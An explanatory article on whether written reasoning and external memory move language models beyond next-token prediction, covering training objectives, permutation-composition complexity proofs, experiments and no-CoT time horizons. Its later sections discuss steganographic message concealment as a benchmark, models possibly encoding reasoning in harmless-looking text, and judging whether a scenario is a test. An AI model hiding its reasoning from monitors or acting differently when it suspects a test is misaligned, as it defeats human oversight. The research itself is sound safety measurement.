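# Do Chain-of-Thought Reasoning and External Memory Make Language Models More Than Next-Token Predictors?

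## What next-token prediction is, and what written reasoning and memory add to it

A language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens, usually words or parts of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Chatbots, coding assistants and reasoning models all produce text by repeating this one operation. Many people infer that these systems are "merely" next-token predictors and that their abilities must therefore be limited.

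Two additions complicate the inference. Current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and can use those steps as input. Many systems also have an external memory, made up of files, databases or notes outside the network, which they write to and consult later. With both additions, the model still predicts the next token, but it does so more often and on different input. How much that matters depends on what "merely" means.

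### One pass, one token

The smallest version of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has 16 layers and a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens, according to *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026). Each input token enters the network as a list of 2,048 numbers. Every layer updates these lists, partly through attention, an operation in which each position draws on the positions before it. After the last layer, the network turns the final position's list into 100,278 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. This process is called a forward pass, and it uses the same 16 layers however easy or hard the next token is to predict.

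A short formula converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $\tau$ is the temperature, a number the operator sets. When $\tau$ is near zero, almost all the probability goes to the highest-scoring token; higher values spread it out. A program then draws one token from the distribution, or takes the most likely one, appends it to the input and runs the network again. This loop, called autoregressive generation, stops at a special end token or a length limit.

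The output format is less confining than it sounds. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of any whole text is a product of next-token probabilities:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

A next-token predictor can match the output distribution of any process that composes whole essays at once, provided that each next-token probability can be computed. The network may not meet this condition, because it has only a fixed number of layers to compute each probability.

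### The sum 29 + 57

*Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021), an early paper on written intermediate steps, uses the sum 29 + 57 as an example. It puts spaces between the digits so that each digit is one token.

Suppose the model has to answer at once. Its input is the sum, and the first forward pass has to give a high probability to "8". The first digit is 8 because 2 + 5 is 7 and 9 + 7 carries a one. So unless the network has memorised the sum, it has to add the right-hand column, carry the one and add the left-hand column, all in that first pass. The program then appends the 8, and a second pass has to produce the 6.

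With written steps, no pass of the model has to do more than add a few single digits. The model first copies out the sum and notes a carry of 0. It then adds the right-hand column, 9 + 7, and writes 6 and a carry of 1. Both are now tokens in its input, so for the left-hand column it can read the 2, the 5 and the written 1, and it writes 8 and a carry of 0. Finally, it copies out the "8" and then the "6".

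Large models can add 29 and 57 without any of this, but longer numbers are harder. Nye and colleagues point out that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, struggled to add numbers of more than three digits when given only a few examples.

Written tokens help because they are the only way a result from the network's top layer can get back to the bottom. Within a forward pass, information moves only upwards, from each layer to the next, and a position can use what lower layers computed for earlier positions. A 16-layer network that answers at once therefore has 16 layers of computation in sequence. If it writes forty tokens first, the sequence can run through 41 passes, or 656 layers. Later proofs show exactly what such extra steps add for idealised networks.

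Each token carries little information, at most about 17 bits when chosen from a vocabulary of 100,278. Nye and colleagues saw an advantage in this, because rounding an intermediate result to a definite token should keep small errors from building up.

### What each stage of training rewards

Training begins with prediction of existing text. For a text $x_0,\dots,x_T$ and a network with weights $\theta$, the quantity that training pushes up is

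$$\mathcal{J}_{\mathrm{NTP}}(\theta)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t\mid x_0,\dots,x_{t-1};\theta)$$

Pretraining adjusts the model to give a high probability to each token that the text actually contains. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process for one family of models. They train on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, then 50 or 100 billion tokens to extend the context window. The result is a base model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example of how a base model behaves. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continues with George W. Bush and then drifts into Jeb Bush, executive orders and a note on the Gregorian calendar, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu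 3 405B, which was trained further, answers in two sentences and stops.

The next stage is fine-tuning on instructions and preferences. For instruction tuning, developers collect prompts with good responses and, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it, train the model on them with the same next-token loss. The goal is still literally to predict existing text, but the text now demonstrates how the developers want the model to behave. Preference training drops that goal. It uses judgments about which of two responses is better to raise the probability of the better one. According to Lambert, instruction tuning updates the model token by token, while preference training works on whole responses and also shows the model what to avoid.

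Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards goes further from the original objective. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, write it as

$$\mathcal{J}_{\mathrm{RLVR}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(q,a)\sim\mathcal{D},\;o\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}\big[r(o,a)\big]$$

The dataset $\mathcal{D}$ holds questions $q$ with known answers $a$. The model $\pi_\theta$ writes a response $o$, and an automatic check computes the reward $r$ by comparing that response with the answer. The formula contains no worked solution. The model may reach the answer through wording that nobody has written before, and the reward applies to the whole response.

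Prediction still takes up most of the training time. Ettinger and colleagues report that their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days, with about 47 spent on the base model and 9 on everything after it. All the stages change the same weights, so later training modifies what the model learned from prediction rather than adding a separate layer.

The stages can also overlap. Dong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a model for reasoning its way to the correct next token of existing text. They started from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and tested it on held-out competition mathematics. Before the new training, on the easiest of three sets of tokens, it predicted 41.60% correctly when it answered directly, almost the same as the model it was built from (41.90%), but only 3.31% when it wrote a chain of thought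 before each prediction. After the new training, it predicted 45.11% correctly with a chain of thought. The format may explain part of the earlier drop, since the task required an exact continuation in a prescribed place. The result still fits the formulas, since training had shaped this model's written reasoning for solving problems, and that reasoning was nearly useless for predicting existing text.

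### Weights, context window, external store

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes three places people may have in mind when they ask whether a model "remembers" something. The weights hold a lossy compression of the training data and stay fixed while people use the model. The context window holds the text the model can take into account at once, including the conversation and whatever the model has just written. An external store is separate from both.

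A chain of thought has to fit in the model's context window, which limits its length. Nye and colleagues worked with a window of 1,024 tokens, while the small OLMo 2 model has room for 8,192 and Olmo 3 for about 65,000. Written steps can also become hard to use reliably over long sequences, according to the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), which describes them as a working memory that grows with the computation.

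An external store has no such limit, but its contents don't affect the model until something copies them into the context. Retrieval software usually does this by searching the store for passages relevant to the current question and inserting them before the next forward pass. Lin cites a test on FreshQA, a set of questions about current facts, in which retrieval improved GPT-4's accuracy by 32.6–49.0% relative to the same model without it.

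The software that does this is part of the harness, the program around the model. The harness assembles the context and controls which tools the model has and what is kept between steps. When the model writes a command the harness recognises, such as a database query, the harness runs it and appends the result to the input. Each call to the model is still next-token prediction, but the loop as a whole can carry out a task. Lin's example is GeneGPT, which connected the code model Codex to genomics databases and scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark, compared with 0.00 to 0.44 for models without tools. That comparison involves several different models, so it is weaker evidence than the FreshQA result, where only the retrieval changed.

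### The first results, 2021 and 2022

The first studies to show the effect of written steps differed in how much help they gave the model. Nye and colleagues mostly trained models to write the steps. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used eight worked examples in the prompt instead of training. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the examples with one sentence, "Let's think step by step". Both 2022 papers used GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems.

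| Work | Task and model | Direct answer | With written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nye and colleagues | Polynomials, 8-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned | 31.8% | 50.7% |
| Nye and colleagues | Polynomials, 137-billion-parameter model, four examples in the prompt | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| Wei and colleagues | GSM8K, PaLM 540B (Google) | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| Wei and colleagues | GSM8K, GPT-3 175B | 15.6% | 46.9% |
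| Kojima and colleagues | GSM8K, GPT-3 175B, no examples | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Kojima and colleagues | MultiArith (easier word problems), same model | 17.7% | 78.7% |

Learning to write out the steps of addition helps a model because it can then write them when it answers, not simply because the steps give it more to learn from. Nye and colleagues took models that had learned to write the steps, trained them to answer directly, and found no significant benefit from the earlier training. Models also need enough data to learn to write useful steps. With only 374 real Python tasks to learn from, models that predicted a program's output directly got 10.3% of test tasks right, while models that traced the program line by line got 5.1%. When about 17,000 more programs were added to the training data, direct prediction got 5.1% and tracing got 17.3%.

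Prompting also had limits. Wei and colleagues found gains only in models of around 100 billion parameters. On GSM8K, the score of an 8-billion-parameter version of Google's LaMDA fell from 3.2% to 1.6% when it wrote steps, which were fluent but illogical. Models of every size gained little on problems that needed a single operation. Kojima and colleagues saw no gain on commonsense questions, and some of their baseline scores depended heavily on the phrase used to extract the answer. On a coin-flipping task, the score without written steps was 12.8% with one phrase and 53.8% with another. On GSM8K, the same change raised that score only from 10.4% to 12.5%, so the choice of phrase cannot explain the jump to 40.7% with written steps.

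These prompts are no longer needed because developers now train models to reason. Ettinger and colleagues, for instance, trained Olmo 3 on examples of reasoning while they were still building the base model.

### What "merely" and "change" can mean

The term "next-token predictor" accurately describes the output format of all the systems discussed so far, with or without a chain of thought, tools or a database. It also describes the training objective of a base model and, formally, of instruction tuning, but not of preference training or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

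People usually use the phrase to claim that a system of this kind cannot do some task, or cannot do it well. Neither of the other claims establishes such a limit. The chain rule shows that the format excludes no text, and the objective determines which predictions training rewards, but not how the network produces them. A network that gives "8" a high probability after 29 + 57 has either stored the sum or learned a way to add. Limits may still exist, and the fixed number of layers in a forward pass is a good candidate for the cause of one. But a claim that one exists needs its own argument, which has to specify whether the model may write out steps before answering and what the harness supplies.

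"Changes what a model can do" is just as loose. It can be about whether, in principle, any setting of the weights would let a network of a given design solve a task at every size, which is settled by proof. It can be about how well a particular model performs in practice, which is measured by scores under a stated set-up. Or it can be about whether the model has gained a new ability, rather than one it already had that a better prompt or more attempts would have brought out.

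The GSM8K results concern what models do in practice. The weights were the same in both columns of the table, and the one sentence that Kojima and colleagues added to the prompt contains no arithmetic, so the model must already have had whatever it needed to solve the extra problems. Wei and colleagues drew the same conclusion when they wrote that standard prompting "only provides a lower bound" on capabilities. The effect of fine-tuning is harder to interpret, because in Nye and colleagues' experiments the weights and the written steps changed together. With external memory, a system that looks up yesterday's notes may do something it could not do before, even though its model has learned nothing. Whether that counts as a new ability depends on whether one is asking about the model or the system. Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities,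 and they have argued most about DeepSeek-R1.

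## Composing permutations: what written steps add to a transformer's computing power

A permutation of five objects is a way of rearranging them. The 120 possible permutations form a group called S5, in which two permutations are combined by carrying out one after the other. The task is to read a long list of these permutations and work out their combined effect. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used this task to test what written steps add to a transformer, the kind of layered attention network behind current language models.

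They write each permutation as five numbers. For example, (2,3,4,5,1) puts the second object in the first place, the third in the second place and so on, and moves the first object to the end. If $\sigma$ is the result so far and $\pi$ is the next permutation, the new result is

$$\sigma\circ\pi=(\sigma_{\pi_1},\dots,\sigma_{\pi_5})$$

Here is a list of three permutations, with the running result after each.

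| Next permutation | Its effect on the running result | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| (2,1,3,4,5) | Swaps the first two entries of (1,2,3,4,5) | (2,1,3,4,5) |
| (2,3,4,5,1) | Moves the first entry to the end | (1,3,4,5,2) |
| (2,1,3,4,5) | Swaps the first two entries | (3,1,4,5,2) |

The order matters. If both swaps came first, they would cancel out and the answer would be (2,3,4,5,1).

A model that writes down the running result only has to combine it with the next permutation at each step. There are 120 possibilities for each, so a table with 14,400 entries covers every case. A model that has to answer immediately must combine the whole list in a single forward pass.

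Researchers call problems of this kind state tracking. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) gives chess, the shell game and evaluating code as examples, and notes that hard cases could occur in ordinary text. If a program swaps some variables over many lines and then prints one of them, predicting the printed value requires following the swaps.

### Why a fixed number of layers runs out

Combining 1,000 permutations one at a time takes 999 operations in sequence. The grouping doesn't affect the result as long as the order stays the same, so a faster method is to combine neighbours in pairs, which leaves 500 permutations, then combine those in pairs, and so on. This takes 10 rounds. Doubling the length of the list adds one round, so a long enough list will need more rounds than a network with a fixed number of layers can perform.

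Some tasks have a shortcut. A network can add a long list of numbers modulo 7 by using attention to average over all positions at once, recovering the sum and taking the remainder. This works because the order of the numbers doesn't matter. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for composing permutations in S5.

Complexity theorists study such limits with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, so it measures how many operations must happen one after another. The table describes three classes of circuit, following *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026). In each class, the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

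| Class | Gates | Depth | What the circuits can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | AND, OR and NOT, with any number of inputs | Fixed | Add two numbers, but not tell whether a string has an odd number of 1s |
| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates | Fixed | Count, multiply and sort; nobody knows whether they can compose S5 permutations |
| NC1 | AND, OR and NOT, with at most two inputs | Grows with the logarithm of the input length | Compose the permutations of any finite group, including S5 |

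A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1, which lets a circuit count in one layer.

Transformers that answer without writing intermediate steps fit into this scheme because a circuit can simulate them layer by layer. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes how to build a small circuit for each part of a layer and join these circuits together. Because the number of layers is fixed, the depth of the combined circuit is fixed too. If the transformer's numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, the result is a TC0 circuit, because averaging over many positions requires majority gates. If the precision is constant, an AC0 circuit is enough.

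Li and colleagues consider constant precision more realistic. Their example is Meta's Llama 2, which uses a 16-bit number format with no value between 256 and 258. A network using this format can't spread its attention evenly over 257 tokens.

### What is proved and what is assumed

In 1986, David Barrington proved that composing S5 permutations is as hard as any problem in NC1. A very shallow circuit can translate any NC1 problem into a list of permutations to compose. So if TC0 circuits could compose lists of every length, they could solve everything in NC1, and the two classes would be the same. Most complexity theorists believe the classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

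The claim that a transformer with logarithmic precision can't compose S5 permutations in one pass depends on this belief. With constant precision, the claim needs no such assumption. If every permutation in a list either swaps the first two objects or leaves everything in place, the final order depends on whether the number of swaps is odd, and AC0 circuits provably can't work that out for long inputs. The result that a transformer can compose S5 permutations if it writes steps doesn't need the assumption either.

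"Can't solve" here only means failing on some lists, which could be very rare. A stronger result holds for A5, the group of 60 permutations that can be built from an even number of swaps. Using earlier work by Miles and Viola and a slightly stronger version of the same assumption, He and colleagues show that the accuracy of any fixed-depth circuit on random lists falls towards 1 in 60, the rate of guessing, as the lists grow.

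### How many written steps it takes

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) showed that the gain depends on how the number of steps grows with the input's length. The table gives the results for an input of $n$ tokens.

| Written steps | Example for 1,000 input tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Nothing outside TC0 |
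| Proportional to $\log n$ | About 10 | Nothing outside log-space |
| Proportional to $n$ | About 1,000 | All regular languages, and nothing beyond context-sensitive languages |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | 1,000,000 for $n^2$ | Exactly the class P |

Log-space contains the problems that a computer can solve with working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Later work lowered this limit to TC0, so a transformer that writes about 10 steps for a 1,000-token input has the same limit as one that writes none. Li and colleagues explain why. If each written token is a 0 or a 1, ten tokens allow only 1,024 chains of thought. A circuit can include a copy of the transformer for each chain, check in parallel which chain the model would have written, and output that copy's answer. This makes the circuit larger but adds only a fixed amount of depth. With 1,000 written tokens,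 the circuit would need $2^{1000}$ copies.

A transformer can compose S5 permutations if it writes a number of steps proportional to the input's length. This task is a regular language, which means that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise it in one pass over the input. It needs only 120 states, one for each possible running result. The upper limit for a transformer with this many steps is the much wider class of context-sensitive languages, which covers the problems that a nondeterministic machine can solve using memory proportional to the input's length.

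P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time bounded by a fixed power of the input length. To let a transformer solve these problems, Merrill and Sabharwal have it write one token for each step of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer with a tape. The transformer doesn't store the tape, so it finds the symbol at the machine's current position by looking back to the last token it wrote when the machine was there. Merrill and Sabharwal note that running a large model that many times would probably be impractical.

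Their constructions use a simplified form of attention, which gives equal weight to the best-matching positions and none to the others. Real models use softmax attention, which gives every position some weight. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a 2026 proof that softmax transformers with logarithmic precision and no limit on written steps can simulate any Turing machine. Giving a language model an external memory is another route to universal computation. The survey also shows that little is certain about the limits of single passes. Theorists haven't ruled out that TC0 contains all of P. If it does, written steps wouldn't let transformers with logarithmic precision solve any additional problems in P.

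### One token for each logic gate

Li and colleagues prove that a transformer with $T$ written steps can compute whatever a circuit with $T$ gates can, however deep the circuit is. In their construction, each written token holds the value of one gate.

They illustrate it with a circuit that has two inputs and two gates. Gate 3 negates input 1, and gate 4 is the AND of input 2 and gate 3. Suppose the inputs are 0 and 1. The transformer then works as follows:

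1. The position encoding, a set of numbers that marks each token's place in the text, also contains a description of the next gate. At the second input, it specifies a NOT gate that takes input 1.
2. Attention fetches the value of input 1, which is 0. The rest of the layer computes NOT 0, and the model writes 1.
3. At this new token, the position encoding specifies an AND gate that takes input 2 and gate 3. Attention fetches their values, both 1, and the model writes 1, which is the answer.

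The network needs only enough layers to evaluate one gate at a time, because it writes down each result and reads it back as input, as it does with the carry in 29 + 57.

This works only if the written tokens encode the gate values. Filler tokens, which carry no information about the problem, give a model more positions to compute over but do not increase the number of operations it can perform in sequence.

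The proof is limited because the position encoding contains the circuit's wiring, so each input length can require a different network. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses one network for all lengths. Both proofs use hand-designed weights and leave open whether training would find them.

### An experiment with and without the steps

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on lists of S5 permutations, starting from random weights. They varied the number of layers and the length of the lists, and gave each model up to a million training steps with 64 fresh examples in each. They compared three settings:

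- In the base setting, the model sees the list and learns to predict only the final answer.
- In the chain-of-thought setting, it learns to write the running results one after another, ending with the answer. Each result it writes becomes part of its input.
- In the hint setting, it learns to predict the running results at earlier positions in the list, but never receives them as input.

Written steps could help in two ways: they let the model perform more operations in sequence when it answers, and they give it more correct values to learn from during training. The hint setting separates these two effects, because a model trained with hints gets the extra values without the extra operations. Nye and colleagues had a similar aim when they retrained their addition models to answer directly.

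Only the models that wrote steps solved the task well. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the rate expected from guessing a number from 1 to 5. The measure was, if anything, stricter for the chain-of-thought models, since it counted an answer as correct only if every written token was right.

Hints did work for adding numbers modulo 7, where shallow networks trained with them did well on lists of moderate length. The results fit the theory because the extra training signal is enough when the task has a parallel shortcut and fails on S5, which probably has none.

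He and colleagues later repeated this kind of test with A5 and measured where single passes fail. They also trained their models on the correct running result at every position. Without written steps, accuracy collapsed at 16 permutations for two-layer models and at 64 for four-layer models, while an eight-layer model got 88.6% right at 64. Models that wrote one running result per permutation had perfect accuracy at every length tested, up to 128.

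### Longer inputs or deeper networks

The theorems about single passes apply to a fixed network as the input grows without limit. Real inputs have a maximum length, and a deep enough network may handle all of them. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, calculated how deep it has to be. They use the method of combining neighbours in pairs and need four layers for each round. For any regular language, a transformer can process a string of length $n$ in one pass if it has

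$$4\lceil\log_2 n\rceil+5$$

layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 permutations, and 80 layers are enough for 262,144. (The paper's own figures, 107 and about 440,000, leave out the rounding.) So the theory doesn't forbid a large model from composing a list of 1,000 permutations without writing anything, which takes 45 layers.

They then trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million A5 sequences and recorded the longest prefix on which the best model of each size was at least 95% accurate. Doubling that length took about 4.8 extra layers, close to the four in the formula. On the fitted line, 6 layers reach about 23 permutations and 24 layers about 310. Widening the network helped far less, since each doubling of the width added only about seven permutations.

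Adding layers is therefore a more efficient way to get sequential computation than writing steps, if a developer can choose the depth in advance. Ten more rounds of pairing are enough for a list 1,024 times as long, whereas the number of written steps has to grow with the list. But a standard model has the same number of layers for every input, while it can write as many steps as its context window allows.

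### What training finds

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them. He and colleagues trained four-layer models without written steps on the group $A_4\times\mathbb{Z}_5$. TC0 circuits can solve the task for this group at every length, but at 128 elements the models got only a quarter of the answers right. They had learned the part of the task that counting can solve and guessed the rest.

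Written steps can fail in the same way. Models trained to write only some of the running results, so that each step combined several permutations, did no better than chance. This failure probably came from training, because the theory allows shorter chains. A model could use a finite table to combine two permutations with the running result at each step, and the number of steps, though halved, would still grow in proportion to the length of the list.

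Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, proved that gradient descent, the standard training method, can teach a one-layer transformer to track an object through a series of permutations if the transformer writes out the steps. To their knowledge, this was the first such proof for a problem believed to lie outside TC0.

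After training on short lists, the model could handle only lists longer by a constant factor. Many different permutations move a given object to the same place, so attention has more trouble picking out the relevant item in a long list. Huang and colleagues could extend the range by repeatedly training the model on its own solutions, doubling the list length each time. Their proof covers a simplified network and an artificial task, so it shows that learning is possible but not that large language models learn this way.

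### Current models on the same task

Large language models fail at S5 on much shorter inputs than the theory predicts. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, Lee (2026) asked Qwen3.8-27B to combine two permutations. Without visible reasoning, it got 3 of 100 right and typically copied the latest permutation as its answer. With written steps, it got 96 of 100. Combining two permutations is a finite problem with 14,400 cases, so no theorem about growing inputs explains the failure. Lee also notes that the theoretical limit doesn't establish why models make errors on inputs of a given length.

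He and colleagues provide more evidence that the theoretical limit isn't the only reason models fail without written steps. They gave older Qwen3 models lists of 4 to 16 rotations described in words. When the models had to answer without a chain of thought, none scored above 3% on A5. They did just as badly on a task with the structure of addition modulo 60, even though the theory permits them to solve it in one pass, since a fixed-depth circuit can do so at any length.

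Current models do much better with written steps, but some still fail on long lists. Lee gave ten models five documents each, and in each document five people swap rooms 1,000 times. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol got every final arrangement right by reasoning alone, while five other models solved at most one document. Nemotron-3-Ultra reached its limit of 32,768 output tokens each time without giving an answer. Sonnet 5.5 used about 30 reasoning tokens per swap whether there were 100, 300 or 1,000 swaps, so its total reasoning grew in proportion to the number of swaps, as one would expect from the theory.

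The models had more trouble composing the swaps than reading them. When they only had to list the swaps and a small program composed them, all seven models that Lee tested both ways solved all five documents. Lee acknowledges that this division of labour is not new, and an ordinary text-matching program did equally well on these uniformly worded documents.

Models may also avoid the problem in everyday text. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) points out that a transformer can look back at its entire input. If a story has recently stated where an object is, the model can retrieve that sentence instead of tracking every move.

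### The function inside the loop

None of these results gives the transformer a new kind of output. Merrill and Sabharwal write the generation loop as repeated use of a single function $f$, which returns the next token for a text $x$:

$$f^{0}(x)=x,\qquad f^{k+1}(x)=f^{k}(x)\cdot f\big(f^{k}(x)\big)$$

The dot means that the new token goes at the end of the text. Li and colleagues call such a function a "next-token generator". Each application of $f$ remains within the limits of a single pass, but enough applications can solve any problem in P. A model that only predicts the next token can therefore compose permutations by applying $f$ in a loop.

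The limit on single passes comes from the transformer's number of layers, not from predicting tokens. Suppose a text lists 1,000 swaps and then gives the final order. An ideal next-token predictor would immediately give that order a high probability, but a transformer with too few layers can't, so it falls short of the ideal on this text. If it first writes out the order after each swap, each token is easy to predict.

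## What models can do when they must answer without written reasoning

The proofs about single forward passes concern inputs that grow without limit, so they don't establish how hard a problem a current model can solve before writing anything down. Researchers have to measure that. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks without a chain of thought ("no-CoT"). The study extends earlier work by Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author.

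### Measuring difficulty in minutes and in tokens

The benchmarks cover mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, tool use and abilities relevant to safety, such as concealing a message in ordinary text. Some require a single token, others a longer answer or several turns with tools. Ward and colleagues wrote prompts for each benchmark and restricted the output format to stop the models from reasoning in writing.

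Ward and colleagues measured the difficulty of each question in two ways. The first is the average time a person needs to answer it with a calculator, pencil and paper but no language model. They used recorded times for some benchmarks and ran small trials for others. For the rest, they showed Claude Opus 4.7 examples of human times and asked it to estimate. The second is the fewest reasoning tokens that o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, used in any successful attempt out of eight. They dropped the questions it never solved.

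For each model, they then fitted a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of difficulty, which amounts to

$$P(\text{correct}\mid t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}}$$

Here $t$ is the difficulty of a question, $b$ controls how quickly success falls as questions get harder, and $h$ is the 50% time horizon, the difficulty at which the model solves half the questions. For example, with a horizon of 3 minutes and $b=1$, a model would solve 75% of one-minute questions and 25% of nine-minute questions.

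| Measure of difficulty | GPT-5.5's horizon | Doubling time | 95% interval | Trend extended to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human working time | About 3 minutes | 373 days | 167–691 days | About 25 minutes |
| o3-mini reasoning tokens | About 1,500 | 437 days | 341–571 days | About 12,000 |

The intervals come from repeating the calculation 10,000 times on resampled benchmarks, questions and model runs. Ward and colleagues also allowed for errors in the human times but not in the token counts, which may be one reason the second interval is narrower. The doubling time stayed roughly the same when they used only measured human times, so Claude's estimates probably don't explain the trend. It also changed little when they removed any single model, and it ranged from 246 to 387 days across subject areas.

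A horizon is an average over many kinds of question, and a model can fail at questions that take a person much less time than its horizon. In Lee's test, Qwen3.8-27B nearly always failed to combine two permutations without visible reasoning, although a person with a pencil only has to copy out five numbers in a new order. Memorisation can also raise the horizon, because some of the benchmarks test factual recall and a model may know an answer that a person needs minutes to work out. Ward and colleagues included many questions that depend on reasoning, but they acknowledge that the measure is imperfect.

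Ward and colleagues regard 3 minutes of human-equivalent reasoning as a lower bound on what GPT-5.5 could do unseen. Reasoning models rarely have to answer without written reasoning, and better prompting might improve their performance. A model could also learn to encode reasoning in harmless-looking text, though the researchers don't claim that models do this. Ward and colleagues think 3 minutes might be enough to decide whether to follow an instruction or to judge whether a scenario looks like a test, but probably not to make a complicated long-term plan.

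### The comparison with METR's horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures horizons for models that may write out their reasoning. Its original study, from which Ward and colleagues took their curve-fitting method, found that the horizon doubled every 182 days. That is about twice as fast as the trend without a chain of thought, where the horizon doubles every 373 days. Over four years, the horizon would grow about 260-fold at the faster rate and about 15-fold at the slower one.

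*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put GPT-4's horizon at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's at 214 minutes, though a later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. GPT-4's horizon is close to GPT-5.5's 3 minutes without written reasoning, but the two models don't necessarily perform equally well. METR uses software tasks that take a model many steps, whereas the suite used for GPT-5.5's figure includes many questions with short answers. A task that takes a person three minutes in one suite may be harder for a model than a three-minute task in the other.

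The two trends diverge after GPT-4. Ward and colleagues' explanation is that most improvements since then have come from written reasoning rather than from more reasoning in a single forward pass. In support of this, they found that even the largest models they tested rarely solved a question without a chain of thought if o3-mini, a small model, had failed to solve it with one.

The difference between the suites may still account for part of the gap. In a software task, a model can run its code, see an error and try again, which helps it in ways that have little to do with the length of its reasoning. To separate these effects, someone would have to give the same models the same tasks with and without a chain of thought.

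### Tasks on which written reasoning adds little

The early prompting studies found little or no benefit from chain of thought on single-operation problems and commonsense questions. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the same kinds of prompts, once with a chain of thought before each answer and once without. The chain of thought raised the score on general instructions (AlpacaEval) only from 54.9 to 57.0, while average output grew from 298 to 460 tokens. It added 4.0 points on MATH-500 (competition problems) and 6.1 points on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions). With the smaller Granite 4.0 Micro, the gains were 0.6 points on general instructions and 1.2 on MATH-500.

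These figures probably understate how much written steps help with mathematics. The version of Qwen3-8B without a chain of thought still produced 394 tokens per problem on MATH-500, far more than an answer needs, so it may have written some of the steps in its response.

Extra computation can't supply a fact that the weights don't contain, which may be why everyday knowledge benefits so little from it. The Decoder's *Math needs thinking time, everyday knowledge needs memory* describes a German team's results that fit this explanation. The team tested looped transformers, which add computation in another way, by running the same layers several times before producing a token. In a model with 12 layers and about 200 million parameters, letting each layer run up to three times raised mathematics scores by 22% relative to the same model without loops. It barely helped with questions about social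 situations or physical intuition, and more repetitions than that slightly lowered performance. When the team added stores of learned information to the network, the looped model improved on everyday knowledge by 2%.

Ward and colleagues note that some models write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. A long chain of thought therefore doesn't prove that a task required one.

### Opaque serial depth

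Testing a model without a chain of thought has drawbacks as a way to measure how much reasoning it can do unseen. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that there is no standard way to get a model's best performance. Prompting alone may not bring out everything it can do, while heavy fine-tuning may teach it new abilities. Also, nobody can run the tests until the developer has chosen an architecture and built the model.

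Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed a measure that needs only the design. Opaque serial depth is the longest sequence of computation a model can perform without passing through readable text. The authors, who work at Google DeepMind, treat the network as a circuit, as the theorists who studied permutations do, except that each gate handles ordinary numbers instead of 0s and 1s. A gate may combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or apply a function to one number. The depth of a network $f$ with weights $\theta$ is

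$$\mathrm{Depth}(f_\theta)=\min_{C}\;\max_{P\text{ in }C}\;\mathrm{Length}(P)$$

where $C$ is any circuit that computes the same function and $P$ is any path through it. The circuit's size can grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of weights, which rules out a giant table of precomputed answers. For a language model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues mark every point where it produces a readable token and take the largest depth between two such points.

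One of their examples is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output. In the first layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and applies a function, which takes two steps. In the second, each neuron multiplies four values by weights, adds the products in pairs over two rounds and applies a function, which takes four steps. The output takes three steps, one to multiply and two to add. The total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

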